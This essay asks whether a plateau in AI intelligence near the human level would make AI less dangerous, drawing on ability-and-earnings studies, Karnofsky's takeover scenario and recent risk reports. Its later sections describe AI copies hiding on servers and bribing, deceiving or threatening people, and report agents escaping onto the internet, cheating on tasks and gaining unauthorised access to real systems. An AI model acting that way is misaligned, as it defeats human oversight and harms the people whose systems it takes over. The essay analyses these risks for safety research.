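The best-known evidence that ability stops mattering also comes from Sweden. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the military test scores of about 59,000 men with their later wages. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above average. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them in pay. According to *You're right* (Low, 2023), the researchers concluded that extreme success probably depends more on family resources or luck than on ability. They acknowledged that some of the cleverest people may prefer interesting work to well-paid work.

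Similar data from Finland differ from the Swedish results only among the highest earners. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, a preliminary draft, used a much larger sample of at least 336,000 men. The results for the two countries look almost the same up to the top tenth of earners. Above that, the ability of Finnish earners rises more steeply instead of levelling off. The top 1 per cent of earners were on average at the 80th percentile of the test, while men at the 90th percentile of earnings were at the 68th. Terviö calls the difference between the countries a mystery. It might come from how each country separates wages from investment income, or from how hard future top earners tried on the test. Until someone explains it, the Swedish plateau is weak evidence of a general pattern.

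Both studies start with high earners and examine their ability. A better way to find out whether ability helps is to start with able people and track how they do. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) did this using four long-term studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. People with higher scores in youth did better later on most measures of work, education, health and social life. On average, ability explained between 0.2 and 25.6 per cent of the variation, depending on the kind of outcome. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained only another 0.1 per cent. The researchers found no score beyond which more ability stopped helping.

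A sample of that size includes only about five people in the top 1 in 10,000, so studies of gifted children are a better guide to the top of the range. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) describe more than 2,300 Americans who scored in the top 1 per cent at about age 13. Researchers divided them into quarters by score and compared their achievements more than 25 years later. In the top quarter, 13.2 per cent had a patent, compared with 4.8 per cent in the bottom quarter. Incomes in the national top 5 per cent were also more common in the top quarter, at 10.5 per cent compared with 4.8 per cent in the bottom quarter.

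So even within the top 1 per cent, higher scorers achieved more. But the bottom quarter were no more likely than the average American to have an income in the top 5 per cent, though they were nearly five times as likely to have a patent. (Most were probably around 40, and some hadn't reached their peak earnings.)

Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013) followed 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 as children. By age 38, 44 per cent had doctorates, 15 per cent had patents and 7.5 per cent had tenure at research-intensive universities, according to Thompson (2016). *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) covers 1,650 people who were in the top 1 per cent at mathematical reasoning. About four decades later, 4.1 per cent had tenure at a major research university, and 2.3 per cent were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies,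 far more than in the general population. The gap in tenure rates between the two groups is only a rough sign that ability still matters at this level, because the groups grew up at different times and some of the 320 qualified by verbal instead of mathematical reasoning.

In *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, Wai and Brown (2021) find little consistent evidence for the long-standing idea that ability stops mattering for creative work above some threshold. Several of the studies that seemed to support a threshold were small, and their estimates of where it lay differed.

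Leadership may be an exception. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, studied how others rated the leadership of 379 mid-level managers. Above an IQ of 128, cleverer managers had clearly lower ratings, according to the British Psychological Society. The ratings were of behaviour, so the cleverer managers may still have made better decisions. But if people find it hard to follow someone much cleverer, a very intelligent leader might lose some of the trust that Patel thinks matters most.

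### Luck and the choice of outcome

Even if the Swedish plateau is real, ability could still help everyone who has it. Suppose a population has 1,000 very able people and 9,000 ordinary ones, and each person has a 1 per cent chance of getting very rich by luck, perhaps by inheriting a company. About 10 able people and 90 ordinary ones will be very rich. Suppose also that half of the able people get well-paid professional jobs but only a twentieth of the ordinary ones do, which gives about 500 able professionals and 450 ordinary ones. More than half of the professionals are very able, but only a tenth of the very rich are. This happens even though able people are ten times as likely to get a professional job and just as likely as anyone else to get very rich.

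Luck can also build on itself. *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a review of the Swedish study, describes a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu in which each success makes the next more likely. Moderately able people greatly outnumber extremely able ones, so most of those who have a long run of luck are only moderately able. If this is how people reach the very top, the Swedish researchers may be right that intelligence has little to do with the largest incomes. That would limit what intelligence can achieve, at least for someone who wants a large income.

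Other goals depend more on ability. Terviö cites a Finnish study in which about 7 per cent of men with the highest score on a spatial reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of men below the median. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* reports that among the most able adolescents, the balance of mathematical, verbal and spatial ability helps predict which field they will succeed in. If many of the cleverest people become scientists, fewer of them will run companies, even if they would have been good at it.

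### Groups and nations

An inventor may also benefit others far more than himself. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Patel argues that having lots of people like him helped Britain build a global empire. Studies of personal income leave out most of what such people achieve.

Patel, citing the economist Garett Jones, says that IQ is only modestly correlated with income among individuals, but that the average IQ of nations is strongly correlated with how well they do. His explanation is that intelligence has spillover effects, because people in smarter societies cooperate more, save more and can coordinate to build things like semiconductors and space shuttles.

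Even if nobody benefited from anyone else's intelligence, ability could correlate more strongly with income among nations than among individuals, because luck and personality average out in a large group. Suppose ability correlates at 0.3 with income among individuals. Everything else that affects income then varies by about 0.95 standard deviations from person to person, but only by about 0.01 between averages of 10,000 people. If average ability varies between nations by 0.2 standard deviations, its effect on average income varies by $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$. The correlation between national averages would then be about 0.99.

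Real nations also differ in their laws and natural resources, so the actual correlation would be lower. It would be better evidence of spillovers if an extra point of IQ was associated with a larger rise in income between nations than between individuals. Even that wouldn't show whether higher IQ raises income or higher income raises IQ, because rich countries can afford to educate their children better and keep them healthier, and both raise test scores.

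Still, Trevithick's case shows that spillovers can be large, and AI might keep more of them than a person can. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Patel's essay also appeared, replied that thousands of nearly identical copies of one AI could cooperate towards a shared goal in ways that people would find hard to stop or even notice. If power comes from cooperation, there is reason to doubt that a lone genius would become powerful, but not that a large group of AI systems would.

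### Accumulated culture

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that people owe their dominance mainly to culture. They copy what others have worked out, add a little, and pass it on. *Limits to Learning*, an essay that applies this idea to AI, gives the example of counting to a hundred, which most children learn but almost nobody would invent alone. Europeans used Roman numerals for more than a thousand years, though they were as intelligent as the people who later learned a better system from Arabic texts. Arctic explorers starved because they didn't know how the Inuit hunted, dressed and built shelters.

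The essay also asks whether you would rather have an IQ of 200 or immediate access to every research paper of the next 50 years. Barak and Edelman make a similar argument. They estimate that the economy has grown about 10,000-fold through the scientific revolution, even though human brains are no better than those of hunter-gatherers. They say Newton got further than Archimedes because he lived later, not because he was smarter.

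This is good evidence that most of the growth in human power since prehistory came from accumulated knowledge. *Limits to Learning* goes much further, claiming that chimpanzees and people differ little or not at all in individual intelligence. That is hard to believe, because psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes, and none learned more than a small part of what a child learns there. The essay also says that culture led people to evolve larger brains and a strong instinct to imitate. So a species needs a certain kind of brain to accumulate culture at all, and the ability to learn almost anything from others is surely part of intelligence.

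### Beyond the human range

All the studies of individuals compare people with other people, who differ much less from one another than from chimpanzees. In the bell-curve model, someone who was average in every other way would have to be about 10 standard deviations above average in ability to be as successful as the head of a large Swedish company. That would be an IQ of about 250, if such a score meant anything, and under a bell curve nobody in history would be expected to have come close. So even if intelligence alone could bring that much success, studies of people couldn't show it. An AI might be that far above average, but there are no data on whether success would keep rising with ability at the same rate over such a distance.

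The gap in intelligence between chimpanzees and people is much larger, and the difference in power is enormous. But people also have language and culture, which this comparison doesn't separate from intelligence. Comparing chimpanzees with hunter-gatherers instead of modern people at least removes the effects of science and industry. Before anyone farmed, people had already spread to every continent except Antarctica, while chimpanzees never left Africa. Those people still had language, clothing and skills passed down from earlier generations, so even this comparison can't show how much of the difference came from better reasoning.

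Barak and Edelman think the jump from apes to people happened once and won't happen again. They compare it to crossing a threshold in computing, above which a machine with enough resources can run any program that another machine can. They suggest that language and then printing took people past a similar threshold, so AI need not surpass people the way people surpass chimpanzees.

As with Deutsch's universal explainers, the argument gives no reason to expect AI to level off near the human level. If total resources are what matter, AI systems could pull far ahead by being faster and more numerous. They also start with much of human culture, since they learn from what people have written, and copies can share what they learn directly. *Limits to Learning* replies that new knowledge still comes from trial and error in the real world, so the time experiments take would hold AI back.

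### The conquistadors

Yudkowsky and Soares also write on If Anyone Builds It that groups of people have often used fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning to dominate others, as the Spanish conquistadors did. Both sides in that example had language, culture and the same kind of brain.

Since both sides had similar brains, the conquest shows the effect of knowledge and resources, in the form of ships, steel, horses and guns, rather than of greater intelligence. It is relevant to AI only if greater intelligence would produce better technology, which seems likely but may take years of experiments.

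The Spaniards' own advantages also don't fully explain their victory. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Most of the army that besieged it came from Tlaxcala and other places at war with the Aztecs, and smallpox had already killed many of the defenders. Other expeditions with similar weapons failed. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico alive.

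Cortés had no authority in Mexico when he landed, but in two years he gained enough, by bargaining and by force, to bring down an empire. He won largely with other people's armies, as Patel could point out. An outsider can therefore acquire the kind of power Patel describes, at least where he finds allies who expect to gain by helping him, as Narváez did not in Florida.

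## Whether a plateau would make AI less dangerous

The Spaniards who conquered Mexico were no more intelligent than the people they conquered. AI systems might likewise overpower people without being more intelligent, if they had enough other advantages.

Suppose AI levels off roughly as Chollet expects. Given enough time, the best human experts could work out anything that an AI system can, but the machines are still faster and forget nothing. (A strict plateau would have to hold speed and memory down too, and none of the arguments for a plateau explains what would do that.)

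### What machines would still have

The AI systems Amodei imagines work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and run around the clock. A year has 8,760 hours, of which a full-time employee works about 2,000. Even at ten times human speed, one system would therefore do about 44 years of a full-time employee's work each year.

Copying probably matters more. Training a surgeon takes more than ten years, and training the next one takes just as long. Once a developer has an AI as good as the best human expert, the developer needs only more chips to run a second copy. The copies can also share a memory, so each can use what any other has learned.

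Copies of an AI system also share its faults. Suppose each training run has a 1 per cent chance of producing an AI with dangerous goals. A million systems from independent runs would include about 10,000 dangerous ones, and the other 990,000 could help to catch them. With a million copies of one system, there is a 1 per cent chance that all of them are dangerous, leaving none to catch the others. The real situation is closer to the second case. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez that if a handful of companies each run a million copies of their best few models, about ten minds "get to decide almost everything".

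### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that human-level AI systems could overthrow humanity if they all tried together. He set aside whether they would try.

He imagined that by about 2036 a developer trains an AI that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Adapting figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that training takes $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes $10^{14}$ a second. The computing power used for training could then run the system for

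$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and run more copies. Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, call this an AI "population explosion".

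People could try to switch the computers off. Karnofsky expects the AI systems to prepare by finding servers that are safe from shutdown. They might bribe, deceive or threaten people into renting property for them, or take over a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work. From there they could develop weapons and wait until they were strong enough to act openly. Running only a few AI systems might not prevent this, because a single escaped AI could copy itself onto computers that people were using for other things.

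He also doubts that spreading AI among many companies and governments would protect anyone. If AI systems side with one another against people, the danger depends on how many of them there are and what they control.

Karnofsky's conclusion depends on the AIs coordinating, which he openly assumes. Hundreds of millions of AI systems that served different owners would mostly hold one another in check, as people do. Naam (2026), in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, relies on this when he argues that a messy world of many competing AIs is safer than a world with one dominant AI. His evidence is that plural societies have historically been more resilient. But no past society consisted largely of copies of a few individuals, and copies are unusually likely to share a goal.

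The AI systems would also need factories and weapons, which take time to build however many planners there are, and people would control the electricity in the meantime. AI systems are still unreliable at practical work. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that the best model passed 45.3 per cent of the tasks in a test of operating a mostly automated laboratory. If Patel is right that power comes from authority and trust, new AI systems would also start with very little power, although people would give them a good deal of it by putting them to work.

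I think Karnofsky succeeds in showing that a takeover wouldn't require superhuman intelligence. Whether numbers would be enough is much less clear.

### The computing power available in 2026

Karnofsky's figures were for 2036, and training runs are still far smaller than he assumed. The largest runs of 2025 used around $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, according to outside estimates, and developers don't publish figures for their newest models. If a run in 2026 takes $10^{27}$ operations, his method gives only about 300,000 copies running for a year.

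But a developer can use more chips than it needed for one training run, so the total stock of chips is a better guide to how many copies could run. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second. Suppose the world's data centres hold the equivalent of 20 million H100s, a reasonable guess for 2026, and the chips run at a third of that speed. If each copy needs $10^{14}$ operations a second, the chips could run about 67 million copies. A company with a tenth of the chips could run nearly 7 million.

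The least certain number is Karnofsky's $10^{14}$ operations a second. A language model does roughly two operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token it writes. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time and writes 50 tokens a second therefore needs about $10^{13}$ operations a second, a tenth of Karnofsky's figure, while writing more than ten times as fast as people talk. But a difficult task can take a model an enormous number of tokens.

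So on Karnofsky's assumptions, no single developer could run several hundred million copies in 2026, but a few million is plausible. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, partly through more efficient software. At that rate, the shortfall could disappear within a few years. Karnofsky also assumes that one system can do any remote job as well as a person. Today's best systems can't do that yet, though they can do many software tasks that take a skilled person a day.

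### Three gains that need no greater intelligence

Noah Smith gives three reasons for thinking AI could transform the economy even if people are already near the limit of individual intelligence. He was writing about productivity, but all three apply to the danger too, because whatever lets AI produce more also gives more power to the AI or to whoever controls it.

Even if intelligence levels off, AI could still replicate, since a company can use the profits from one data centre to build another. Smith compares this to finding a way to manufacture land in any city. Robots would extend this replication to physical work, and a data centre the size of a football field could control a robot as small as an ant.

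AI could also collect tacit knowledge, such as the small tricks that make Zeiss's mirrors so smooth. Chinese firms spent four decades learning how to separate rare earths cheaply. Smith suggests that American refiners could catch up by giving workers smart glasses and gloves that record what they do, and letting AI find improvements to test. But this could also remove a safeguard against biological weapons, because making one takes laboratory skills that published papers leave out. An AI that had watched thousands of technicians might be able to teach those skills.

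His third reason is that AI may be able to use "cloud laws", regularities that people can't put into words. A system that used them to control a plasma would be superhuman at that task, which seems at odds with a plateau. Smith attributes this gain to memory and the ability to handle data, not to cleverness. The safety concern is much the same either way, because people would have trouble checking a decision based on a pattern nobody could state.

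### What a million agents can do

A plateau for individual systems would do little to make AI less dangerous if copies could easily combine into something cleverer than any of them. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) expect something like this, with societies of agents that can do more than any one model.

In his October essay, Naam argues that the evidence points the other way. Adding agents solves a given set of problems faster, but it does much less to increase the difficulty of the problems they can solve, and that second gain soon shrinks and may stop. He thinks even billions of copies of today's models would struggle to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. He also cites figures from OpenAI, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold.

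The OpenAI figures may reflect the constraints on experiments more than the abilities of agents. AI experiments need their own computing power, which extra tokens don't supply, and the agents might have chosen better experiments without running many more. Naam's curves for a billion agents also extend far beyond anything researchers have tried. He admits that there is less experimental data than he would like, and expects to revise his conclusions.

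Other tests partly support him. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked groups of four agents to make a decision. The evidence shared by all four agents favoured the wrong option, and only one or a few of them had the facts that favoured the right one. In most model families, the groups chose correctly in only 17 to 36 per cent of runs, although a single agent with all the evidence was nearly always right. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85 per cent of runs, so the problem may shrink as models improve. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Ethan Mollick (2026) says he had expected that people would need to design how agents work together, much as they design companies, but was wrong because AI is learning to do it.

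Toby Ord's analysis, which Clark summarises, is less discouraging about swarms than Naam's. Ord found that ten times as many agents achieve about as much as one agent using three to five times as many tokens. That puts $\lambda$, the exponent that accounts for researchers getting in one another's way, at about 0.5 to 0.7. A swarm of four needed twice as many tokens as one agent to do equally well, but could in theory finish in half the time. Ord had hoped for a lower $\lambda$, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely. Ord's and Naam's analyses are compatible if extra thinking by a single agent also soon stops helping with the hardest problems.

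How much Naam's argument reduces the danger depends on the task. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* reports large gains from adding agents when the work divides into parallel parts, but small gains or even losses when each step depends on the last. Much of the work in Karnofsky's scenario divides easily into parallel parts. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 to break into a company's computers succeeds, and the attempts are independent. After 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent, and after 50,000 it is more than 99 per cent, even if none of the agents is brilliant. Inventing a new weapon or running a war is more sequential, so a million ordinary experts might do little better at it than a thousand.

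### What a plateau would remove

A plateau would make it much harder for one developer, or one AI, to pull so far ahead that nobody could respond. If every system stops at about the same level, the leader's rivals catch up. A company could still run more copies of its AI than its rivals, but it would need data centres and power stations, which take years to build and are difficult to hide.

More efficient software is an exception, because it would let a developer run many more copies without building anything new. This is Ord's labour explosion, and it could happen during a plateau in intelligence. A sudden lead in the number of copies is probably less dangerous than a sudden lead in intelligence, for Naam's reasons, but it might still be decisive in work that is easy to split among many copies.

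A plateau would also rule out plans that no person could ever understand. If the best experts can work out whatever an AI can, they can follow its reasoning when it shows them, though they may not have time. The written versions of the Riemann proof would take one person years to read. A fraud could go unnoticed in a business plan of that length, even if every page were simple.

### What a plateau would leave

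People could still misuse AI, because human experts can already do terrible things and AI at their level would give many more people access to their expertise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists new biological weapons, swarms of drones, and a takeover by the people who control the AI among the dangers of rapid AI progress. Such a takeover may not require superintelligence. Would-be dictators have always depended on officials and soldiers who might refuse orders. Human-level AI could do the officials' work and, with enough robots, the soldiers' work too.

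People could also lose control gradually. If AI manages a warehouse as well as a person for a tenth of the price, firms that keep human managers lose business. AI may then replace the people who supervise the managers, and those who draft the regulations. Each replacement can make sense to whoever makes it. After twenty years, few people would know how to do these jobs, and taking them back would be ruinously expensive. A plateau near the human level would hardly affect this process, because it only requires AI that is cheap and good enough to do the work.

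A plateau also wouldn't prevent systems with bad goals from working together. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an update on the book of that name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe how OpenAI's agents began escaping onto the internet in May and were breaking into other companies' systems by July. Swarms of the agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. These cases are weaker evidence of bad goals, because the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, which turned out to be false. None of the incidents at either company required a superintelligence.

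### Time for oversight

The hopeful view is that a plateau would give people time to learn how to control AI. Without a plateau, each new generation of AI may behave in ways that tests on the previous generation didn't reveal. If systems stayed at the same level for decades, researchers could study their failures and fix them, and the fixes would be less likely to go out of date.

*Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025), a reply to MIRI's position document, gives a political version of this view. It predicts that halting AI development will become easier as AI reaches the human level, and for a while afterwards, because more capable systems would change the minds of the many voters and politicians who still think AI is mostly hype. The blogger is about 85 per cent confident that AI able to convince most voters that AI is a bigger concern than nuclear weapons will arrive before AI able to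 conquer the world. Human-level AI could also warn developers about its successors and help governments enforce an agreement. A plateau would allow more time for all this to happen.

Some researchers would create such a limit on purpose. In a position paper, Macmillan-Scott, Gavenčiak and colleagues propose combining many agents with limited abilities and resources in a way that people can follow. They propose this in addition to making single agents more capable.

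The main reply is that the amount of activity to oversee would keep growing even if intelligence didn't. Davenport (2026) argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that people can keep track of perhaps ten agents at most, and wants governments to outlaw large swarms. In Anthropic's investigation of its four incidents, a simple scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for closer review. Someone reading one a minute, full time, would need about 77 years to get through them, so Anthropic had Claude review them.

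If AI capability levelled off, AI monitors could be as capable as the systems they watched. But they might also be copies of those systems, with the same faults. Monitors from a different developer would be safer, though they may have similar faults if the developers trained on similar data.

People might also waste the time. At first, a two-year pause in progress looks the same as a fifty-year one, and a government that mistook a pause for a permanent plateau could end the inspections it would need when progress resumed.

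### Where capability stops

How much safety a plateau would bring depends on its exact height. In a report published in August 2026, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing bad goals was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train good goals into the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

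The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. The reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that the public version leaves out.

Anthropic's own case also relies on limited ability. The first claim in its *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and one limitation the report lists is that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. A plateau would make such a change less likely. But the margin of safety already seems to be shrinking. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*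 (2026), a separate assessment of AI that does AI research, also judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

If AI had stopped improving in July 2026, its limited capability might have remained a reason to think it safe, at least until the number of copies grew much larger. A plateau at the level of the best human experts would be less reassuring. The best human spies and fraudsters sometimes go undetected for decades, and limited capability would no longer be a reason to trust an AI that could do the same. Safety would then depend on the training and safeguards that Jurkovic and colleagues found less convincing.
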